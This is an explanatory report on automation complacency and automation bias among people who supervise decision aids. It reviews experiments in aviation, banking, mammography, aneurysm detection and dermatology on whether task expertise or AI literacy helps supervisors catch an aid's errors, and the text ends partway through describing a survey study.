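# Automation complacency and the training of people who supervise decision aids

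## What is automation complacency, and why does it happen?

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who oversee an automated system to check it less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that they miss its failures. The term comes from aviation, where accident investigators used it to describe crews who had stopped watching their instruments. It now applies much more widely, because people in many fields have to approve a machine's output, such as a suspicious spot marked on a mammogram, an object named on a radar screen or a score given to an insurance claim.

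An invented case from a bank illustrates the problem. A program scores every outgoing payment and recommends either "release" or "hold", and an analyst confirms or changes the recommendation before the money moves. Late on a Friday, a payment of 2,000 comes up with "release" beside it. The analyst could check the account's history and ring the customer, which would take a few minutes. But she has released several hundred payments this week, has heard of no fraud among them, and has forty more waiting, so she clicks "release" without checking. That is nearly always the right decision, but this time a thief has taken over the account, and her review was the bank's last safeguard against the theft.

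### The terms

The program in this example is a decision aid, a system that detects, classifies, scores or recommends but leaves the decision or its approval to a person. The analyst is its supervisor, the person who must check the output and may accept, change or reject it. The term doesn't depend on rank, so a junior doctor who reads a scan with a computer's marks on it is also a supervisor.

Complacency concerns how often the supervisor looks. In automation bias, a related problem, she lets the aid's output replace her own search for evidence and her weighing of it. An analyst can open the account history, as the bank's rules require, and still read it having already settled on "release". Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. The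 researchers also hold that experts are as open to the problem as novices and that training does not prevent automation bias. Both claims bear directly on any qualification standard.

These mistakes come in two forms. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid raised no alert. A commission error is following an aid's advice when it is wrong. If the bank's program flagged only suspicious payments and the analyst missed a fraud because it wasn't flagged, she would be making an omission error. In the Friday case, she made a commission error, because the program recommended "release" for a fraudulent payment and she complied.

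People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject an aid's advice even though the advice is right or the aid is more reliable than their own judgement. Employers want calibrated reliance, which means that supervisors accept the aid's advice when it is right, override it when it is wrong, and rely on the aid in proportion to its actual reliability.

| | Supervisor follows the aid | Supervisor rejects the aid |
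|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct acceptance | False override (as a habit: algorithm aversion) |
| **Aid is wrong** | Missed error (omission or commission) | Caught error |

Two rates summarise a supervisor's position in this table. The catch rate is the share of the aid's wrong outputs that she detects and corrects. The false override rate is the share of its right outputs that she changes to a wrong decision. Neither rate is much use alone. Suppose, for example, that the program is right on 980 payments out of 1,000.

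- An analyst who clicks through everything ends with 980 right decisions and a catch rate of zero.
- An analyst who catches 14 of the 20 errors, and spoils 10 of the 980 right outputs, ends with 984.
- An analyst who catches the same 14 but spoils 49 ends with 945, and the bank would have done better without her.

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a supervisor catches the aid's errors. The analyst who never checks the aid's output scores 98%, only a little below a colleague who stops most of the fraud. Measuring a catch rate directly usually requires seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs that someone places among the real ones, because in ordinary work nobody has a list of the aid's mistakes.

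### Three meanings of "experienced"

The word "experienced" causes confusion here because it covers three attributes that a person can have separately. Task expertise is skill at doing the underlying job without the aid. A former fraud investigator who has worked hundreds of cases by hand has it on her first day at the bank. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, which a graduate might gain from a machine learning course. System experience is time spent working with one particular aid. A clerk may have three years of it without ever having investigated a fraud from start to finish.

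Task expertise could help a supervisor by giving her something to compare the output with. AI literacy could give her a reason to expect errors in general, and perhaps some idea of where they cluster. Experience with the system can teach her where this program goes wrong, if she sees it go wrong. But several hundred Fridays without a visible problem can also give her a reason to stop checking.

Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, remarked in 1981 that experience, training and knowledge can all contribute to complacency, although people count on them to prevent accidents. *Complacency*, an essay by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance on whether the idea helps accident investigators, quotes the remark as a paradox. Distinguishing the three kinds of experience resolves much of the paradox. A pilot with ten thousand hours has both more skill at flying and a longer record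 of systems that worked, and the two can have opposite effects on complacency.

### How attention leaves the machine

The classic demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments using a flight simulation on a desktop computer. A total of 40 people took part, over four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants had to track a target by hand, manage the fuel supply and oversee an automatic routine that looked for malfunctions, all at the same time. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice when it did.

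The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions that it detected. For some participants it stayed either high or low throughout, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability kept switching and 33% when it stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. When the researchers removed the tracking and fuel management tasks, leaving only monitoring, people caught nearly every failure, whether reliability switched or stayed constant.

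The result with monitoring alone suggests that people miss failures because their attention is elsewhere. The failures were no easier to see, yet on this evidence people who missed two in three while also tracking and managing fuel would have missed almost none if monitoring had been their only task. In tracking and fuel management, people see the effects of attention or neglect immediately. They rarely do with a gauge under automatic control, so over several minutes they come to look mostly at the tasks that need them.

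The constant condition included people whose routine was steadily poor, which does not fit well with the usual summary of this experiment, that people relax when a machine is very reliable. Those participants had plenty of evidence that their routine missed things, but its reliability did not change. People may settle into a fixed pattern of looking whenever a machine behaves in a fixed way, good or bad, and the switching may have kept breaking that pattern. Knowing that the system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to keep a supervisor looking.

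The laboratory routine also failed far more often than any aid that a bank or hospital would buy, missing about one malfunction in eight even at its high-reliability setting. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, moved closer to real conditions by letting the automation fail once in a half-hour session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people who only watched, and more of them missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early. A supervisor who meets one error a month is in a harder position than anyone in the 1993 study, because those participants got regular practice at catching errors.

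An older explanation for such lapses is that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth's wartime studies of radar operators established that people detect fewer faint signals as a watch goes on. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. That may be right, but the near-perfect monitoring in the single-task condition shows that people can come close for half an hour when the signals are clear and they have no other task. Most workplaces offer neither condition, and the competing work is usually the one an employer can change.

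### Trust and the missing feedback

Competing tasks explain why a supervisor looks away, but most researchers turn to trust to explain why she feels comfortable doing so. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is an attitude, whereas checking is a behaviour, so the analyst could thoroughly distrust the program and still not ring the customer because of the queue. Usually, though, a run of correct outputs raises trust and reduces checking.

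A run of correct results is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If a program is right 98% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 36% of 50-payment stretches will contain no errors (0.98^50). An analyst who has just seen such a stretch cannot tell whether the program errs once in 50 payments or once in 500. If the errors are costly, that is mainly what she needs to know.

The analyst's record of the program's performance is also biased, because she remembers every payment she releases unchecked as a success unless somebody tells her otherwise. A defrauded customer may complain three weeks later, to another department. So the less she checks, the fewer errors she sees and the more reliable the program seems, which leads her to check even less. This continues until a failure is too large to overlook.

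People can become complacent without being careless. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance, built as a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, as well as the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and occasionally handing control back to the operator. A model made to fit known results cannot prove that people work the same way, but this one does show that ordinary learning can produce the pattern, even in a network that has no attitude towards its work.

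### The price of disagreeing

Checking takes effort, and acting on what the check reveals takes more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI risks with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a large randomised experiment on this point, *Bias in the Loop* (2025). The experiment's design separates the effort of correcting an error from the difficulty of seeing it.

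The researchers first surveyed people about their attitudes to AI and automation, using a six-item scale. A week later they invited the same people to do what looked like an unrelated job, reading carbon dioxide emission figures out of tables in company reports. The final sample was 2,784 people who completed all ten tables. Each table came with a suggested answer that the researchers presented as AI-generated but had prepared by hand, a method known as a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. Expert annotators had already established the right answers, so the researchers could count who caught the errors seeded in the suggestions.

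The experiment randomly assigned participants to one of eight conditions, which varied three factors: whether the first few suggestions were good or bad, whether accurate work earned extra money, and whether people who marked a suggestion as wrong then had to supply the right figure. Requiring a correction had a marked effect. People who had to supply one engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag errors. Both groups saw the same tables with the same errors, and differed only in whether rejecting a suggestion took more work than accepting it.

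Many real systems have this asymmetry. An analyst can accept "release" with one click, but changing it to "hold" may mean choosing a reason code, writing a note and dealing with an annoyed customer. Participants in the experiment who were sceptical of AI also detected errors more reliably than those who favoured it. This is a correlation, because scepticism can't be assigned at random, whereas the finding about effort is based on random assignment.

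These people had little at stake, however, because they were annotating emissions tables for a research project and a wrong figure would hurt no one. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their outputs, suggests that this matters a good deal. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four that did not find the bias had domain experts doing tasks from their own field, and where experts on familiar tasks did show it, the evidence was much weaker.

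The survey's explanation is that crowd workers have no incentive to review the advice properly. That may be right, but the counts are small, and the survey's breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. The experts in these studies also had both more skill and more at stake, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The survey also found the bias mostly in studies of prognosis, where the task is harder and a person has less to check the machine's answer against.

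### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can fail by giving bad advice or by giving none, and the two failures are not equally harmful. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant. One control group worked without an aid. The other groups had an aid that performed perfectly for several trials, long enough for them to come to depend on it. The aid then failed without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

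While the aid worked, participants made faster and more accurate diagnoses with less mental effort. When it failed, all three got worse. Participants took longer and were modestly less accurate when the advice disappeared, but accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong. This is probably because people can see that advice is missing and know they must make the diagnosis themselves, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks just like the correct ones that came before it.

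Omission errors are probably worse in practice than in this experiment, because the participants who lost their aid could see that it was gone. When a fraud program fails to flag a payment, the analyst sees nothing unusual, since unflagged payments appear all day. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should be designed to show lower confidence when it is uncertain, so that bad advice no longer looks the same as good advice.

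### Is complacency a real thing?

Some of the best-known researchers in the field dislike the concept, partly on moral grounds. Moray and Inagaki wrote in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), as quoted by Aerossurance, that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" for missing a signal, when the fault may lie in a poorly designed system. The label is easy to apply after an accident, and it shifts attention from screens, staffing and targets to one person's character.

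Moray and Inagaki's other objection, which is logical and harder to answer, is that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time, so even the best possible schedule of looking will miss some failures. To establish complacency, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the person checked less often than that. The 1993 experiment counted detections but did not measure how often people looked, so by their standard the 33% detection rate is poor, but its cause remains undetermined.

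One attempt to apply the standard produced mixed results. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a cost function for dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation and derives from it the best strategy, which is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should make people less alert as they go on.

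A broader attack came from Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, who used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion in scientific dress. They made three charges:

- Such a model swaps one label for another without breaking the large idea into things that anyone can measure.
- It is immune to falsification. The crew missed the warning because they were complacent, and the evidence for their complacency is that they missed the warning.
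- It spreads easily to situations that it was never meant to cover.

Accidents on the British railways may be an example of the last. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers back to 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. Aerossurance, which reports the figure, wonders whether investigators were using the word as a convenient label. In one near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015, a team had walked back along an open line before lunch without incident, so they did it again after lunch. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, had proposed in 2012 that investigators describe such cases in terms of how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate. Those terms fit Bessacarr better than a theory about monitoring machines does, because no automated system was advising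 the team.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics by defending three constructs that had faced the same criticism: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around her), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments support all three and that researchers can measure each one. Complacency is not one of the three, so the reply supports it mainly through trust. The critics have since extended their argument to the whole discipline. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) trace the discipline's troubles to its habit of treating people as components of a work system.

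The charge that complacency is a circular explanation seems right about accident reports but wrong about the experiments. An investigator who finds complacency after a crash has usually inferred it from the crash. Parasuraman and colleagues set the conditions in advance and predicted which group would miss more failures, and the results could have shown no difference. The criticism still supports describing behaviour rather than guessing at states of mind, as Dekker and Hollnagel themselves recommend. Defining complacency by how often people check the automation largely does this, provided that somebody can say how often they should check.

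### When a check pays

For a single output a simple rule gives an answer. Let *p* be the aid's accuracy, *d* the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, *L* the loss if a wrong output goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. The output is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the check then saves *L* with probability *d*. On average, a check pays when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

In the bank example, a fraudulent payment costs 2,000 and a check costs 10 in the analyst's time. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

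| Aid's accuracy (*p*) | Chance a check reveals an error (*d*) | Expected saving | Cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.7 | 28 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.995 | 0.7 | 7 | 10 | No |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 8 | 10 | No |

A competent analyst should check every payment if the program is right 98% of the time. If the program improves to 99.5%, the same check loses money, and even a perfect check, with *d* equal to 1, would only break even. An analyst who then stops checking will catch no fraud, but she is not complacent by the definition at the start of this section. The example illustrates Moray and Inagaki's point that an analyst's behaviour can be optimal even when her catch rate is zero.

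That conclusion depends on treating all payments alike. Suppose all the 99.5% program's errors fall in one-tenth of the payments, and the program marks that tenth as uncertain. The error rate in that tenth is 5%, and a check by the competent analyst is worth 70 and costs 10, so she should check every payment in it and none of the others. This is the argument for the confidence display that Wickens and colleagues recommend. The display works only if the program's uncertainty tracks its errors.

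The rule also leaves out the harm that a check can do. An analyst who looks closely will sometimes convince herself to hold a legitimate payment. If that happens in 4% of the checks on right outputs, and each wrongful hold costs the bank 500 in lost business, the expected harm at 98% accuracy is 19.6 per check. Subtracting that from the saving of 28 leaves 8.4, which is less than the check's cost of 10. Checking may therefore not be worth a supervisor's time if she has a high false override rate, even if her catch rate is also high.

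The result of the formula also depends on whose losses and effort are counted. The bank bears the loss of 2,000, while the analyst has to spend the few minutes on the check and keep up with the queue and the daily target. If she feels a missed fraud as a loss of only 200, the check is worth 2.8 to her, and it is sensible for her to click without checking. The crowd workers in the annotation studies were in a similar position, since they had almost nothing to lose from a mistake and checking took real effort. An employer who sees complacency in such a person may be seeing a correct response to the incentives that the employer set.

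The last row of the table matters most for training. The program is no better than in the first row and the stakes are the same, but this analyst has had little training and her check reveals only one error in five. Checking now costs 10 and saves 8. Requiring her to check everything will slow the bank down and stop very little fraud, and she may well notice this and stop looking. At this accuracy, checking breaks even at a *d* of 0.25, so it would be worth doing if she became even modestly better at recognising fraudulent payments.

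## Are novices misled more often than experts?

The untrained analyst in the bank example caught only one error in five, perhaps because people who cannot do a job unaided cannot tell when an aid has done it wrong. She may distrust the program and open every account history, but she doesn't know what a stolen account looks like, so she has nothing to compare the recommendation with. If this hypothesis is right, task expertise should be the first requirement for a supervisor, and a novice's approval adds little safety, however careful the novice is.

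Testing this is harder than it sounds, because a supervisor can approve a wrong output for two reasons. She may not have known the right answer in the first place, or she may have known it and let the aid change her mind. Only in the second case has the aid misled her. Let *u* be the chance that she would be right on her own about a case that the aid gets wrong, and let *m* be the chance that the wrong advice then changes her mind. Leaving aside the odd occasion when bad advice nudges someone towards the right answer,

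catch rate = *u* × (1 − *m*)

and the aid misleads her in a share *u* × *m* of the cases it gets wrong. Here is how that works out for two invented supervisors.

| | Right alone (*u*) | Changes her mind (*m*) | Catch rate | Share misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| **Expert** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The aid misleads this expert more often than the novice because she would get more answers right without it, yet she still catches five times as many errors. Researchers who count caught errors and researchers who measure how far accuracy falls could therefore study the same two people and reach opposite conclusions.

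### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Every image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

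| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of these mammograms. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

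The inexperienced radiologists' deference to the AI may have been quite reasonable given what they believed. They rated its accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own grading skill at a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Their mistake was to overestimate the AI's accuracy, which ten correct suggestions in a row had encouraged them to do.

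The experiment cannot separate *u* from *m*, because nobody read the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the inexperienced radiologists would probably have misgraded them anyway. Each figure also comes from only a few readers, since the 27 participants were split into three groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The simulated AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, and a clinic would soon stop using an aid with that error rate.

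The artificial error rate is useful because it makes the difference between the groups visible. If the aid were right 98% of the time and the radiologists behaved exactly as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would score 78.5% overall and the very experienced group 81.6%. As with the bank's analysts, most of the difference would not show up in overall accuracy.

### Readers who started level

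A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating *m*. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. They searched for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, and rated how suspicious each scan looked. Some marks were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where a small vessel branches off and another on an artery that divides and rejoins.

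When inexperienced readers assessed the scans without the AI's false alarms, they rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the false alarms, they did so in only 7 of 30. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups started at almost the same level, so a difference in unaided accuracy on these scans can't explain why the false alarms swayed the inexperienced readers more.

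One possible reason is that dismissing a false alarm takes a skill that reading the same scan unaided may not. A novice may call a scan clear without noticing a widened branch, but once the aid has marked it, she has to explain why it is not an aneurysm. A reader who has seen a hundred such branches can identify it easily. An unaided test on the same scans would not measure this expertise. With only nine readers, though, two or three unusually suggestible people could have produced most of the effect.

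Knowing the right answer does not always prevent deference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors still in specialist training, on breast images accompanied by an AI's estimate of risk. They gave a BI-RADS grade and then chose how to manage the patient. When the estimate was wrong, their grading did not get significantly worse, but their choice of management did. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had picked the right grade, they changed the management plan to fit the AI's mistaken estimate. The opposite pattern, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in 4.3%.

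These residents could do the part of the task that the hypothesis treats as decisive, but in about a fifth of those cases they still followed the aid. A supervisor therefore seems to need this skill, as the hypothesis holds, but also something more. All the participants were trainees, so the experiment leaves open whether a consultant would have kept to the plan that followed from her own grade.

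### Experts let errors through too

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that experts are as open to automation bias as novices came from an older literature, much of it from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional airline pilots in a simulator opportunities for both omission and commission errors, and the pilots made both. When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. This is good evidence that expertise doesn't make anyone immune, but the experiment included no novices, so it doesn't show that experts are as susceptible as novices.

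Medical studies have had similar results. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support, and that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. Skill also doesn't help readers who don't look at the image. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. The radiologists also looked less closely at those images.

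*Do as AI say*, an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), best shows how the two measures can differ. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with advice attached, and the advice was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, though the label sometimes attributed it to an AI.

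| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong diagnosis on both badly advised cases** | 28% | 42% |
| **Right diagnosis on both** | 28% | 17% |
| **Catch rate implied by those shares** | 50% | 38% |
| **Fall in accuracy from right to wrong advice** | 40 points | 38 points |

Accuracy fell equally in both groups, but the radiologists caught clearly more errors because they started from a higher accuracy. The figures imply that with good advice they were right about 90% of the time, against about 75% for the others. A hospital deciding who should approve X-ray reports needs to know the share of errors each group catches, and task expertise improved that share.

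The radiologists were also much better at recognising poor advice when asked to rate its quality. They gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from an AI, but in their diagnoses they followed it just as often as advice that supposedly came from a colleague.

Parasuraman and Manzey's claim therefore holds in a weak form, that experts often follow wrong advice. The stronger form, that experts follow it as readily as novices do, fits the fall in accuracy in Gaube's study but fits the mammogram and aneurysm results poorly.

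### Laypeople, students and physicians

In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison that seems to favour expertise much more strongly. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes clinical training as a "firewall" against an AI's mistakes. The details in the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), support a more modest conclusion.

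In one study, 623 laypeople judged whether photographed skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. When a large language model explained the AI's answer in plain prose, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the images where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. When people saw only the AI's prediction, accuracy rose by 8.6 points where it was right and fell by 14.6 points where it was wrong. The explanations came from GPT-4V, a 2023 model, so the effects may differ in size with current systems.

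The other main group, 153 primary care physicians, had the much harder task of naming the disease in a photograph from a pool of 34 conditions. Wrong AI predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy. However, their first diagnosis, made before they saw the AI's answer, was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. The laypeople, who chose between two options, started at 69.7%. In the terms used above, the physicians' *u* was so low that they had few correct answers for the AI to change, so we can infer little about *m* from their stable accuracy.

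Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant deferential if she was right only on images where the AI was right. Students were more likely to be deferential than physicians, by an estimated 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). In both groups, people with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. This is the fairest test in the study, but it supports the hypothesis only weakly. The definition also counts students as deferential if they ignored the AI completely and didn't know the disease.

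In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the same research, Zewe reports that the most deferential users had performed worst without the AI. Among laypeople, the deferential users scored 65.8% unaided and the rest 72.5%. Some of that gap comes from how deference was defined. To count as deferential, a person had to finish with wrong answers on both images that the AI got wrong, and someone who misjudged those images at the start was more likely to do so. The gap is 0.8 of an image out of 12, so those two images could account for all of it.

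The physicians' resistance also depended on making their own diagnosis first. When they saw the AI's answer and an LLM explanation before giving a diagnosis, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher.

### Who gains from right advice

Studies find fairly consistently that novices gain more than experts from a good aid. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies and 67,700 diagnostic evaluations, found that AI support improved clinicians' performance at every level of training, with non-dermatologists gaining the most and dermatologists the least. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports a test of PanDerm, an AI model for skin images, in which accuracy improved by 17% among clinicians with low competency, 12% among those with medium competency and 6% among those with high competency.

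Experts gain less from a decision aid partly because they have less room to improve. A clinician who is right 84% of the time can gain at most 16 points, whatever her attitude to advice. Novices may also gain more because they agree with the aid more often, which helps when the aid is accurate. The 41 clinicians in the PanDerm test reached 80% accuracy with the model's help, and the model alone reached 81%, so on average their review did not improve on the model's answers.

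The gains can also come with more false alarms, which a single headline figure does not show. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of reviews, reports that sensitivity rose with AI from 64.6% to 92.5% for generalists and from 84.2% to 86.3% for expert dermatologists. But the generalists' specificity, the share of harmless lesions that they correctly left alone, fell by 6.3 points, while the experts' did not fall. The generalists' additional false alarms would be consistent with accepting the aid's warnings without being able to tell which were correct.

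The pattern looks similar in radiology, though the evidence is thinner. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* compares readers by experience across 13 studies. In one study, where 18 readers looked for lung nodules, AI brought the sensitivity of readers with less than five years' experience close to that of readers with ten or more. Many of the other subgroups contained only one reader.

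None of these gains shows that a novice can supervise an aid. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors only correct advice, with or without marks on the image showing where the problem was. The marks improved the diagnoses of internal and emergency doctors by 5.7%, bringing them level with the radiologists, who improved by a statistically insignificant 3.4%. When all the advice is correct, a doctor who copies it gets the same score as one who checks it. An employer who sees novices match experts while using a reliable aid therefore cannot tell whether the novices are checking its advice.

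### Years served and measured skill

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis that novices are misled more often comes from Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions, and measured how far the AI moved each radiologist's estimates towards the truth. Some radiologists improved and others got worse. Years of experience, specialising in the chest and having used AI tools before did not predict which radiologists improved, and neither did skill, measured by each radiologist's error without the AI.

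This conflicts with the mammogram results less than it seems to, because the studies measured different outcomes. Yu's figure averages over all the AI's predictions, most of which were close to the truth. The analysis covers about 176,000 judgements in which the AI was off by less than 20 points on a 100-point scale, and only 371 in which it was off by more than 80. The AI improved radiologists' estimates by 0.7 points in the first set and worsened them by 16.8 in the second. Even if experts handled those 371 judgements twice as well as novices, the overall average would hardly change. The study therefore shows who benefits from having this aid, but provides much less evidence about who catches its worst errors.

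Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were generally still more accurate with it. The AI changed their scores but had little effect on their ranking, so an employer could still use an unaided test as a fair guide to who would make better decisions with the AI.

Yu and colleagues also point out that studies of this kind can make weak readers appear to gain from the AI even when they have gained nothing. A radiologist who has bad luck with an image the first time will tend to do better on it the second time, with or without help, so the problem arises when researchers use the same images to measure both her skill and her improvement. When Yu and colleagues analysed their own data this way, they found a strong relationship, in which each extra point of unaided error appeared to bring roughly a third of a point of benefit. The relationship was no longer statistically significant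 when they measured skill on one set of images and improvement on another. This is less of a problem for studies that group people by profession or length of service, because chance on the day doesn't affect those.

Length of service has a different weakness in that it may not measure skill at all. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had working passport officers compare photographs with the person in front of them. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and in a further test they did no better than students. Some officers were extremely accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had been in the job. One likely explanation is that officers, like the bank analyst, can work for twenty years and seldom find out when they were wrong.

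Medicine offers smaller examples of the same gap. The two radiologists in *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a lung cancer study, had 26 and 15 years' experience. The one with 15 years performed better unaided, and only the more senior one's accuracy improved significantly with the model. Among the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, those with more experience made more accurate diagnoses, but neither experience nor any other characteristic the researchers recorded predicted who would follow wrong advice.

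Asking people to rate their own expertise is not obviously better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found essentially no correlation (−0.08) between dermatologists' self-reported expertise and how much an AI's explanations helped them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* criticizes most experiments for relying on such self-ratings and recommends adding more objective indicators, such as education, role, certificates and years of experience. These are easier to verify, but neither their role nor their years of experience made the passport officers accurate. Testing people on the task itself takes more work, but it seems to be the only one of these methods that measures what the hypothesis is about.

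The test also has to use a task that the experts do in their own jobs. The same survey mentions two experiments in which people with domain knowledge, such as medical students, did show automation bias, both times on work unlike anything they did in their jobs. In one, they had to label medical articles by topic, and knowing medicine apparently gave them little protection.

Even within the right task, an expert's advantage depends on her skill on the cases that the aid gets wrong, which may not be typical. In the dermatology study, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and people tended to do better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. An expert helps a great deal there because she is strong where the AI is weak. In Gaube's 2021 chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, wrong advice did particular damage on two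 films where the abnormality was in a place that readers often miss, behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. A radiologist who is right on 90% of ordinary films may be right on only 40% of films like these. If those are the films that the aid gets wrong, she cannot catch much more than 40% of its errors, however hard she looks.

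## Does knowing about AI protect a supervisor?

AI literacy might give a supervisor a reason to doubt an output, and it is much cheaper to provide than task expertise. A hospital can send all its staff on a short course about AI, but it can't train them all as radiologists. AI literacy is also the kind of preparation that the EU's AI Act names.

A supervisor's catch rate is *u* × (1 − *m*), where *u* is her chance of being right on her own and *m* is the chance that wrong advice changes her mind. A general course on AI is unlikely to change *u*, but it might lower *m*. If a course made the hypothetical novice immune to wrong advice, her catch rate would rise from 0.12 to 0.3, the value of *u*, and no higher. She might also start rejecting right advice, so a fair test of AI literacy has to measure how people respond to both right and wrong advice.

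### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study of the question. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in 2022. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

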